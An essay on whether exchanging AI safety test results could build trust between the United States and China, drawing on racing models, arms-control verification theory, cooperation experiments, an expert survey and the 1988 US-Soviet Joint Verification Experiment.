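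Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk generally grows as the leader moves further above the threshold. If the danger is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, but a strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing is. In pacing, firms that are level advance only as fast as the threshold rises. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing can both be stable, so much depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

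Firms also find it harder to keep pacing if they can hide their newest capabilities until deployment. Suppose safety advances half as fast as capabilities can at full speed. A firm that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. If monthly tests revealed its internal capabilities, the lead would be worth only about two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

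*Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a related model in which each firm must decide when to stop. If the danger is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rival did. When the firms can observe each other only imperfectly, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

These models are compatible with the earlier ones because they address a different question. Capability results can make a race more dangerous if the two sides can respond only by racing harder, but they can make mutual restraint possible if each side can slow down on condition that the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states choosing whether to race or pause, and includes the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from uncontrolled AI. A shared test could change a government's estimate of any of these, and some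 of those changes could favor racing.

A rival usually learns little from exchanging results on released models, since it can often test them itself. Exchanging results matters much more for unreleased models, which developers have more reason to keep secret.

### How much openness a rival can exploit

Even if both governments want to restrain themselves, they may be unable to prove it safely. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to monitor it. Monitoring has to give the rival a good enough chance of catching a violation, but reveal so little else that the rival would not do better by attacking or by using what it learned to arm itself.

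Suppose the rival needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If inspections that thorough expose few other secrets, the two states can make a deal. If inspections with more than a 40 per cent chance of detection would expose too much, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. Without this trade-off between detection and secrecy, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitored state could accept more thorough inspections.

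The trade-off is worse when a weapon is small, quick to make, or hard to tell from civilian equipment, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also worse when other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons for these reasons. AI software resembles a cyber weapon, but the largest training runs need thousands of advanced chips, which a rival may be able to see without entering the building. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think this gives rivals fairly good visibility for now, though that could change. They point out that it would also help a country sabotage a rival's project.

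Refusing inspection is poor evidence of cheating. Iraq obstructed intrusive inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, because it believed that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. An honest government might refuse access to its AI laboratories for a similar reason.

For the isolated-network test described earlier, the balance depends on what the government hands over:

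- **Methods.** A protocol without the attack techniques describes the stages of the test and how to score them. It says nothing about the sender's current capability, so it is unlikely to change the race, and it gives the rival little to exploit. It also gives little assurance.
- **Aggregate results.** A report that the model stole the file in 38 of 100 attempts reveals capability but not how the model did it. This is enough to produce the effects in the race models, even though the sender has exposed few technical secrets.
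- **Detailed results.** Full logs show which weaknesses the model found, which instructions brought out its best performance and perhaps where its safeguards failed. A rival could use them to improve its own model or to attack the sender's. But it would also need this kind of detail to judge whether the reported score was honest.

The complete test package is even more sensitive. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that an evaluation of a model's ability to conduct cyberattacks could also help train a model to carry them out. A practice network with a clear goal and automatic scoring is much of what a developer needs for training by trial and error, because the developer can run the model through it thousands of times and reinforce whatever succeeds.

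RAND prefers talks on less technical subjects, such as incident reporting and the "red lines" at which a capability becomes more concerning. It acknowledges that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. Better safety methods could also encourage China to use AI in riskier settings.

### Where cooperation carries the least risk

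Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of cooperation by asking whether each could speed up AI development generally, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Speeds up AI generally | Helps a rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely in most areas | Avoidable in many areas | Possible, for example details of chips or data-centre security | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
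| Protocols | Unlikely on established topics | Minimal where knowledge is already shared | Avoidable if the protocols stay general | No direct route, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Possible, though the added effect may be small | Possible, but hard to do undetected on a shared system | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or hidden tampering |
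| Evaluation | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase high scores | Possible through elicitation techniques or precise measures of dangerous abilities | Depends on the subject | Little from building joint datasets, more from joint testing |

This comparison is why they prefer verification research and protocols, but they added that rivals need not avoid infrastructure or evaluation. Their conclusion about evaluation depends on the subject and form of the work. Testing whether a model produces false or biased content requires few secrets, unlike testing its cyber abilities. Foundational research on what makes a test reliable also looks fairly safe. So does work on evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI models, which does not seem to carry the same risks as testing the models directly.

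These are expert judgements, given in the paper without probabilities, and they predate much of the current discussion between Washington and Beijing. Still, they suggest that governments will find it easiest to share material that reveals little about how fast they are moving or whether they would exploit a pause.

### Whether the most informative exchanges are the least safe

A government that hands over its most sensitive test material takes a serious risk without proving much about its intentions, because theft of that material would hurt trustworthy and untrustworthy governments about equally.

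The three-month delay in deployment proves more and doesn't require anyone to share test material, but it is hard to verify. A rival can rule out internal use of the model only by inspecting the systems where the developer keeps its other secrets. Trust and security therefore conflict most when governments try to verify that a rival is holding back.

This conflict also makes acceptance less informative. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of trustworthy rivals and 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones accepted the exchange, and one acceptance raised an official's trust from 0.30 to 0.63. If fear of espionage means that only 30 per cent of trustworthy rivals accept, an acceptance raises trust only to 0.39.

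### Sharing less

Governments can reduce some of these risks by keeping the test questions and answers secret. In the network example, one government would publish the stages and scoring rules but withhold the network, its planted weaknesses and the scoring software. The other would build its own version. This deprives the rival of ready-made training material and prevents developers from training a model on the answers before a test. But two networks built separately may differ in difficulty, so the scores would be hard to compare, and neither side could reproduce the other's results.

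A sealed testing system might help. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test data private. If such a system also kept the model private, a government could run its test questions on a rival's model without revealing either one to the other side. Both sides would have to trust the system, which is one reason to start with joint research on verification.

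Another option is to report only whether a model crossed an agreed threshold, such as stealing the file in more than half of its attempts. This hides the exact capability gap and, like the vaguer danger report in the earlier example, may be more credible than an exact score.

Partial disclosure can sometimes do better than either secrecy or full disclosure. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system advises an attacker and a defender about which of four situations they are in. If the system always reveals the true situation, the defender's expected payoff is 1/2. If it identifies two of the situations but sends the same message for the other two, the payoff rises to 3/4. The example applies only loosely to states, because both players trust the adviser, whereas rival governments would be reporting on themselves.

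Reporting only whether a model has crossed a threshold can still lead rivals to speed up. If both governments announce that their models have crossed it, each learns that the other may be close to its own level. Such reports are also a weak safeguard for mutual pacing, because a developer could advance a long way without crossing the next threshold, and its rival wouldn't know to respond. With more thresholds, the rival would find out sooner, but the reports would also reveal more about the gap between the two.

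The reports would be safer if the governments had already agreed on what each would do when a model crossed a threshold, such as pausing deployment until the model's safeguards passed a further test. RAND lists such "if-then commitments" among the less technical subjects Washington could discuss with Beijing. Each government would still need a way to check that the other had paused.

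## What experiments and surveys show about conciliatory steps

Formal models assume that players calculate the odds correctly and act on them. Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people behave, mostly by having students play simple games for small sums. Osgood's GRIT strategy combines words with acts, but many of the experiments test only one of the two.

### How a laboratory can test GRIT

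Researchers can test GRIT with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or compete. They might earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both compete, while a player who competes against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player always earns more points by competing. Over many rounds, a player who competes now may lose the partner's cooperation later, so cooperating can earn more points overall.

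To test a strategy, the experimenter replaces one player with a program that follows fixed rules. Participants often believe they are playing another person. The experimenter can then compare how much participants cooperate with different programs.

A program based on GRIT sends a message announcing a wish to reduce tension, then cooperates. For comparison, a second program can make the same moves without the message. If participants cooperate more with the first program, the announcement caused the extra cooperation.

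A general announcement could plausibly help the other player interpret a cooperative move, which might otherwise look like a mistake, a sign of weakness or a trap. If the same is true of governments, one that publishes a testing protocol should also say that it is trying to reduce tension and hopes for a response.

Even a clear success would be only partial evidence that talk works, because the program would act as announced and participants could check this within a few rounds. The result would not show what happens when a government announces a policy of openness and then shares nothing.

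The wording of an offer affects how soon the other side can check it. If a player says "I will cooperate", the next round shows whether that was true. Saying "If you cooperate, I will" is safer for the speaker, but the listener can catch a lie only by cooperating first and risking exploitation. Osgood's strategy uses unconditional offers, and the state making them takes the first risk.

A test like this also measures only whether people cooperate, not whether they are right to. The program has no hidden aims. If it followed GRIT for 20 rounds and then exploited its partner for the next 10, participants couldn't tell the difference during the first 20. So a good result would show that GRIT can win cooperation, but an untrustworthy rival could use it for the same purpose.

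### How much talking helps

Researchers have tested talk alone in many games, usually social dilemmas, in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effects and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average participant who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who could not.

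The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). This is a reason to expect more from meetings between testers than from an exchange of documents, though a test protocol contains far more information than the short notes players exchange.

A much larger analysis, *Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It compared 2,340 results from six decades of research, covering 229,528 participants. Of the features examined, communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) raised cooperation most. The same was true in experiments that deliberately varied these features, which matters because games that allow talking may differ from other games in several ways.

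According to *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, studies with two-way communication had clearly more cooperation than studies with one-way communication, which had no more than studies with none. The estimate for one-way communication is imprecise, so a modest benefit is still possible. A government that publishes a protocol and invites a reply is sending a one-way message, at least until the reply comes. Under GRIT, the sender also backs up its announcements with cooperative moves, and the other side can respond with its own.

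Talk also seemed to help more where interests conflicted more. Jin and colleagues measured conflict with an index:

index = (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all compete) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

A low value means strong conflict. The example game above scores (3 − 1) / (5 − 0), or 0.4. By their estimates, communication roughly doubles the odds of cooperation in a game that scores 0.2 but raises them by only about a third in one that scores 0.8.

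This looks like the opposite of the theory of cheap talk, in which words convey less as interests diverge. One explanation is that people whose interests nearly match already cooperate, so talk has less to add. Another is that people in experiments are more honest than the theory assumes, perhaps because they dislike breaking a promise to someone they have just spoken to. The pattern is also uncertain. When the analysis included only games between real partners, communication still raised cooperation, but the link between the size of this effect and the degree of conflict was no longer statistically clear.

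*Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of experiments on shared resources, concludes that talk improves cooperation when it makes participants aware of their common problem and helps them find different solutions and agree on one. Shared test results could make two governments aware of a common problem by showing that their models have the same dangerous ability, but the governments would still have to agree on what to do about it.

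The review also reports that communication has a weaker effect when participants must pay for it. This is consistent with the theory of costly signals, because honest and dishonest players pay the same fee. The fee may simply discourage conversation.

None of this shows that talk reveals who is trustworthy. Most participants in these games probably had no strong wish to exploit their partners, so talk could help them coordinate. American and Chinese officials would want to learn from the exchange whether the other country has such a wish.

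### A laboratory test of Kydd's model

Yoder and Haynes tested conciliatory acts without words. They recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, to play a version of Kydd's two-round reassurance game in a laboratory at Purdue University, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions.

At the start of each game, a computer paired two players at random and assigned each a type, trustworthy or untrustworthy. Players could not talk to each other. They knew their own type but not their partner's, although they knew the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

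The second-round payoffs gave each type the right motives:

| Outcome for the player | Trustworthy player | Untrustworthy player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player competes, partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both compete | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player cooperates, partner competes | $0 | $0 |

If trustworthy partners cooperate and untrustworthy ones compete, a trustworthy player with trust *t* expects *t* dollars from cooperating and 0.67*t* + 0.33(1 − *t*) from competing. Cooperating is at least as good when *t* is one half or more. Players who started with a trust of one third therefore needed some evidence from the first round before it made sense to cooperate in the second.

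The first round had the same payoffs multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Afterwards, each player saw what the partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize, and said how confident they were in the guess. Then they played the second round.

Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. According to the model, trustworthy players should have cooperated in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of stakes and initial trust. In 14 of them, two trustworthy players should always have cooperated in the second round.

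| What the model predicts | What happened |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy pairs cooperate most in the second round after middling first-round stakes | Held |
| As first-round stakes rise, untrustworthy players stop cooperating sooner than trustworthy ones | Held |
| Cooperation is better evidence of trustworthiness when more is at stake | Held: trustworthy players made under 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest |
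| Players revise their beliefs more after a costlier cooperative move | Held |
| With suitable stakes, trustworthy pairs can reassure each other however low their initial trust | Mostly failed: when trust began at one third, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs did not cooperate in the second round, even after middling stakes |
| Trustworthy pairs always cooperate in the second round under most conditions | Failed: even with high initial trust, the best rate was 54 per cent |

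The first four results are good evidence for the distinction between steps that risk little and steps that risk a lot. They also let us estimate a likelihood ratio from behaviour instead of inventing one. If about half of all players were trustworthy, a cooperative move at the lowest stakes was up to 1.5 times as likely from a trustworthy player as from an untrustworthy one. At the highest stakes, the ratio was almost 6. For the official who starts at a trust of 0.30, the low-stakes move would raise trust to about 0.39 and the high-stakes move to about 0.71.

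But trustworthy players were much less willing to cooperate at the highest stakes, so their partners rarely saw such convincing evidence of trustworthiness. Demanding test exchanges have the same problem, because trustworthy and untrustworthy governments may both refuse them.

The model predicted that when initial trust was high and first-round stakes were low, untrustworthy players would cooperate to set up a larger betrayal, so first-round cooperation would reveal nothing. In practice, enough of them took the immediate gain that cooperation was still some evidence of trustworthiness. Some real rivals may be just as impatient, which would make low-stakes exchanges more useful than the theory suggests. But a government with a long-term plan to win a technology race is less likely to reveal its intentions for a small early advantage than a student with a few cents at stake.

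The failures came partly from excessive pessimism. In some conditions, trustworthy players could expect to earn more by cooperating in the first round, given how other participants actually behaved. They still competed 43 per cent of the time in those conditions. For example, with high initial trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, expected earnings over the whole game were $0.91 for cooperating in the first round and $0.65 for competing.

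Dislike of risk may explain some of these choices. But the players who competed when they should have cooperated also identified their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time against 79 per cent for those who cooperated, and their trust rose less after they saw the partner cooperate. However, players stated their beliefs after making their first move, so some may have become suspicious to justify a choice they had already made.

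Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some people think. A costly signal that would convince one official could therefore fail to convince a colleague.

### Why hawks and doves read the same concession differently

Surveys of the American public suggest that this also happens outside games. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The experiments tested whether costly signals "speak for themselves", as most formal models assume.

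Kertzer and colleagues found that doves, who needed reassurance least, were the most likely to change their minds. Doves accepted a concession that required sacrifice as evidence of good intentions, while hawks tended to discount it, so the concession widened the disagreement between the two groups. The researchers attribute this to motivated scepticism, the habit of accepting information that fits one's general outlook and dismissing information that doesn't.

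The gap in trust between doves and hawks can widen even when both reason correctly. Suppose a dove puts the probability that a rival is trustworthy at 0.60 and a hawk puts it at 0.10. Both then see an act that is four times as likely from a trustworthy rival as from an untrustworthy one. If both apply that ratio correctly, the dove rises to 0.86 and the hawk to 0.31, and the gap grows from 50 percentage points to 55. Motivated scepticism is a further step, in which the hawk decides that the act was hardly more likely from a trustworthy rival. If the hawk uses a ratio of 1.2, the hawk's trust rises only to 0.12.

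In a testing exchange, a few more steps that involve sacrifice would eventually win over hawks who only started with less trust, but even a long series may not persuade hawks who also discount each step. Sceptical officials or legislators may then be able to block a policy of restraint. To persuade such hawks, a government would have to find out which acts they could not easily explain away. A hawk who fears that the rival is secretly racing, for example, might give some weight to inspections of data centres but none to a shared set of biology questions.

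People may also treat good and bad news differently. In the survey experiment in *Quick on the Draw*, Americans read the mobilisation of a small part of another country's army as convincing evidence of hostility, but did not regard the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. Some asymmetry is reasonable, just as refusing an exchange that requires little reveals more than accepting it. But removing a large part of an army is a considerable sacrifice, and ought to count as at least some evidence of conciliatory intent.

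If officials react in the same way, one cancelled visit or one suspicious test result could undo the effect of several successful exchanges. A government that begins a series of steps would then do well not to promise anything it might have to postpone.

Discussing the evidence in a group may not correct these habits. In a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm, Kertzer and his collaborators found that groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less when given new information. Resolve differs from trustworthiness, so the result applies only indirectly, but it suggests that a committee may keep its first impression of a rival despite considerable later evidence.

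### What students can and cannot show about states

Most of this research tests undergraduates playing for a dollar, and governments may not behave the same way. Yoder and Haynes offer a partial answer, which is that students should depart from a rational model more often than officials if they are less experienced and less careful. The students still responded to stakes as Kydd predicted, so the result supports his model more strongly than it first appears to.

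By the same argument, the low rates of cooperation may understate how often officials would cooperate. Yoder and Haynes concede this, but they doubt that the difference is large, because their participants included economics students who could understand the game well. They also cite research in which military officers and students made decisions differently, so the results may not apply unchanged to officials. Officials may be more suspicious than students, since they can lose their jobs for trusting a rival that cheats but rarely lose them for distrusting one that would have kept its word.

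The wider research offers some reassurance about the participants. The supplementary analysis by Jin and colleagues found no clear difference in cooperation between student and non-student samples, or between participants who received real payments for their decisions and those who did not. But ordinary adults are not national security officials, and a dollar payment is tiny next to what a government thinks it could lose in an AI race.

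The structure of the games is a more serious limitation. Players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment knew the exact chance that their partner was trustworthy, the stakes, and what the partner had done. A government that receives a rival's test score knows none of these things precisely. It may not even know whether sharing the score was a cooperative move, because the rival could have tested a weaker model. The worst that could happen to the players was to earn nothing, and they could start again with a new partner a few minutes later, which a government that misjudges a rival may not be able to do.

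Experiments are therefore most useful for judging general claims. They are good evidence against the view that costly cooperation can never reassure anyone, because it reassured many people who had only a few cents at stake. They are also good evidence that people can fail to reassure each other even when a suitable signal exists. They cannot show how likely reassurance is between states, so the 54 per cent success rate of trustworthy pairs is not an estimate of the chance that Washington and Beijing would succeed. The large effect of face-to-face talk comes from people who mostly spoke only for themselves, whereas a diplomat can make a sincere promise and then fail to get it approved at home.

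### What people with experience of US-China talks expect

Surveying people who have worked on the problem avoids some of these difficulties. In 2026 Kimmel, a former US diplomat who did the research as a fellow at the AI policy organisation GovAI, polled two small groups. The first was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was six people who worked on AI safety or took part in "Track II" dialogues, unofficial meetings between experts from the two countries.

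Kimmel asked them to rate twelve possible topics for government talks on AI safety from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility was the chance that talks could make meaningful progress on the topic, and value was how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials rated only two topics as more likely than not to lead to productive talks. One was nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement under Biden. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The group from unofficial dialogues and AI safety was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

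The poll doesn't show which group is right. The officials may know more about how such talks fail. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and a testing exchange could end the same way for reasons unrelated to AI. The other group may know more about the technical work, but may also be more hopeful because its members chose to work on it.

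When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

- the risk that AI models could help someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

Kimmel says the first three are strong because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. He recommends starting with exchanges of information that demand little of either government, then moving on to closer technical and political cooperation. This sequence is close to Osgood's, except that the two governments would negotiate it.

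This shared interest also makes these topics poor tests of trustworthiness, since even an untrustworthy government would want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists. Talks could probably begin with general descriptions of risks and safeguards, but they would reveal more about each side's intentions only if one side eventually had to give something up.

Thirteen people are too few for precise conclusions. If one former official had rated a topic one point higher, the average for the seven former officials would have risen by 0.14 points, which could change the order of topics with similar scores. Kimmel also found the participants through his professional connections and referrals, so they may be more likely than a random sample to share his views. All seven former officials had served the US government, and their feasibility estimates include guesses about what Beijing would accept.

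Kimmel did not ask whether progress on a topic would make either government more confident in the other. An expert could rate a topic 5 for both feasibility and value and still expect the two governments to remain just as suspicious of each other.

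## What joint technical work did between Cold War and later rivals

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety often cite this Joint Verification Experiment as an example of rivals whose technical work helped advance arms control. Bucknall and colleagues open their paper with the same example.

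Cases like this have an advantage over laboratory games because real governments made the decisions and had a great deal to lose. But nobody can know how relations between Washington and Moscow would have developed without the experiment. They were improving for many reasons in the late 1980s, and a joint project may have resulted from that improvement and contributed little to it.

### Why the two sides disagreed about Soviet tests

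Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit took effect in 1976, and both governments said they were keeping to it, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278, and the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit.

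*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives a detailed account of the dispute. Neither writer was a neutral observer. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the American environmental group that put the first Western seismic stations near a Soviet test site, and van der Vink worked for IRIS, a university consortium that later installed more. Their technical points are easier to check than their account of American motives.

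In the 1970s each side expected to measure the other's explosions from abroad, with the instruments that record earthquakes. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth. Stations around the world record the height of the first waves to arrive, and seismologists average the readings into a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, the energy of the explosion, with a formula of this kind:

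magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

The values of A and B come from past explosions of known size. The United States mostly used its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so a Soviet explosion looked larger from abroad than an American one of the same size. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device they exploded on an Alaskan island.

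Soon after the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. In 1977 its scientific advisers agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for the site. They recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, because they wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so making only half a correction leaves a sizeable error. Suppose, for illustration, that the full correction would divide the raw estimate by 2.25. Half of it would divide the estimate by only 1.5, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would appear to be 225. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh blamed neglected geology of this sort for what they considered false charges of Soviet cheating. Two governments could have the same quarrel over AI if they tested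 models on practice networks of different difficulty and compared the scores.

A second argument was about random error. American officials said that seismic estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union might therefore be testing at 300 kilotons while the instruments showed 150. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of reading as 150 or below. It had about the same chance of reading above 600, so a government that cheated could not count on the error to hide the violation.

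Explosions produce several kinds of wave, and combining them could also have improved yield estimates because their random errors are independent. If each kind gives a yield to within a factor of two, *n* kinds together give it to within a factor of exp(ln 2 / √*n*), which is 1.6 for two kinds and 1.5 for three. But some of these waves are hard to measure from far away, so better estimates required instruments inside the Soviet Union. Correcting properly for the test site also required the true yields of some Soviet tests.

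Only Moscow could supply either one. The treaty required both sides to exchange data on past tests, but only after they had ratified it, so senators who withheld their consent because they doubted the measurements also blocked the data that would have improved them.

*Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, held that remote seismic instruments were not accurate enough for effective verification of the 150-kiloton limit.

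### The Soviet moratorium

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. This was close to Osgood's strategy, since the Soviet Union announced the halt publicly, acted alone and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The moratorium may have been a smaller sacrifice than it appeared, because a government can largely make up for a pause by testing more before and after it. Van der Vink and Paine report that from 1984 to 1987, a period that includes the whole moratorium, the Soviet Union carried out 61 underground explosions and the United States 62.

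American officials were familiar with this manoeuvre. Before the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the United States had tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times that yield, and it assumed that the Soviet Union had done the same. According to *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, which is sceptical of a complete ban, an earlier moratorium, begun in 1958, ended when the Soviet Union unilaterally resumed atmospheric testing in 1961.

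Even a genuine pause in nuclear testing was hard to confirm. On 1 August 1986, instruments picked up a tremor near the Soviet Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are uncommon. Data from stations in the region could not show whether it was a bomb. Smith writes in *Geosciences* that data from more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake.

Kydd's view that proposals of this kind barely changed American beliefs is easy to accept here, because the moratorium did Moscow little lasting harm and outsiders could not fully verify it. But it gave Moscow a reason to let them try, since observers could support its claim that it had stopped testing.

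### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan. American university scientists set up the first on 9 July, as Berger, Brune and colleagues reported in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987). The agreement also provided for three matching stations near the Nevada test site, and personnel from both countries were to run all six. According to an NRDC status report, by late 1986 the partners were planning a computer network, the first of its kind, to carry the data between the two countries.

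Both sides were open about their purpose. A leading Soviet scientist told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Moscow had approved the project to convince sceptics that monitoring devices on Soviet soil could verify a test ban. For the first seven months, the Soviet Union set off no explosions to record.

By the standard of Kydd's model, allowing the instruments was a better signal than the moratorium because it was riskier for a government that planned to cheat than for one that meant to keep its word. A government that planned to test secretly in Kazakhstan would have had to work around the instruments, while an honest one lost only some secrecy. However, the visit revealed little about Washington's intentions because the NRDC was a private group, and Washington had no obligation to accept its findings.

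In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets seemed willing. The White House rejected the plan, even though it had complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In June 1988, it told a House committee that stations there would serve no practical purpose for checking its preferred method.

The project did lead to a larger one. IRIS saw that Moscow would now allow foreign instruments, and in April 1988 it and the Geological Survey negotiated their own agreement. By 1993 the partners were building towards about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union, with a similar number in the United States sending data the other way. The first project fairly clearly contributed to this expansion, since its stations showed that others were possible. There is much less evidence that the first stations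 changed anyone's mind in the Reagan administration.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

Ronald Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, shortening it. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. Scientists estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

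The administration claimed that the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. Like seismology, it measures ground movement and infers the energy, so it has similar sources of error. At a depth of about 700 metres, misjudging the distance between bomb and cable by one metre shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The method works only when the testing country announces an explosion in advance and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect secret tests.

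The United States and the Soviet Union tried the technique at nuclear explosions in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side measured the yield of both explosions with its own version. The host had to let foreign weapons scientists work close to a live nuclear device. In Leavitt's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), Wade, who took part in the negotiations, recalled that both delegations included intelligence agents and that the Soviet visitors caused tension among workers at the Nevada site.

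The Nevada result reflected poorly on CORRTEX. The Washington Post reported readings of 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. According to the Soviet news agency TASS, the distant seismic instruments that American specialists had dismissed as unreliable gave 140, the planned yield. American officials said the test was legal, and the readings were within the method's stated margin of error. But for years Washington had treated similar readings of Soviet tests as evidence of likely violations.

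Seismic methods also gave a yield for the Soviet explosion. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used existing calibration curves and obtained 113 kilotons. Earlier in 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had published *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, which examined whether the 150-kiloton limit was verifiable. It concluded, in a passage quoted by van der Vink and Paine, that CORRTEX would not do significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods. A witness for the administration called the study "flawed", but the administration supplied no supporting evidence when the House committee asked for it.

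The experiment was still useful to the negotiators. Each side had now brought its equipment to the other's test site, installed it and obtained a usable reading. In June 1988 they had also exchanged the data on past explosions that the 1974 treaty called for, including the yields of five Soviet tests. New protocols in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's larger explosions on site and to use seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate had twice failed to complete ratification, but on 25 September 1990 it consented unanimously.

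American accusations had softened by then. In February 1990 the Bush administration, in its first report on Soviet compliance, dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence had suggested them.

### Whether the experiment caused any of this

The case for a real effect is that the US government had named a technical obstacle, joint work removed it, and ratification followed about two years later. The change in the compliance report is also consistent with better measurements and the exchange of data on past yields.

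Van der Vink and Paine think the obstacle was largely an excuse. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing, and an argument about how to measure large, announced explosions postponed any discussion of a complete test ban. They quote a Pentagon official who wrote, soon after leaving office in 1988, that some colleagues saw the limitations of the CORRTEX method as virtues for this reason. They also speculate that Soviet weapons scientists welcomed the method because it eased pressure for a complete ban in their own country.

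Events after ratification support part of this argument. President Bush's administration said further limits would have to wait for an undefined period of implementation. The treaty required little new restraint, since both governments already claimed to respect the limit and more accurate missiles had reduced the military value of large tests.

Nuclear testing declined for other reasons. In February 1989 two Soviet tests leaked radioactive material, and a popular movement formed against the Kazakh test site, which closed in 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev began another moratorium in October 1991, France joined it in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a nine-month pause on US tests in September 1992.

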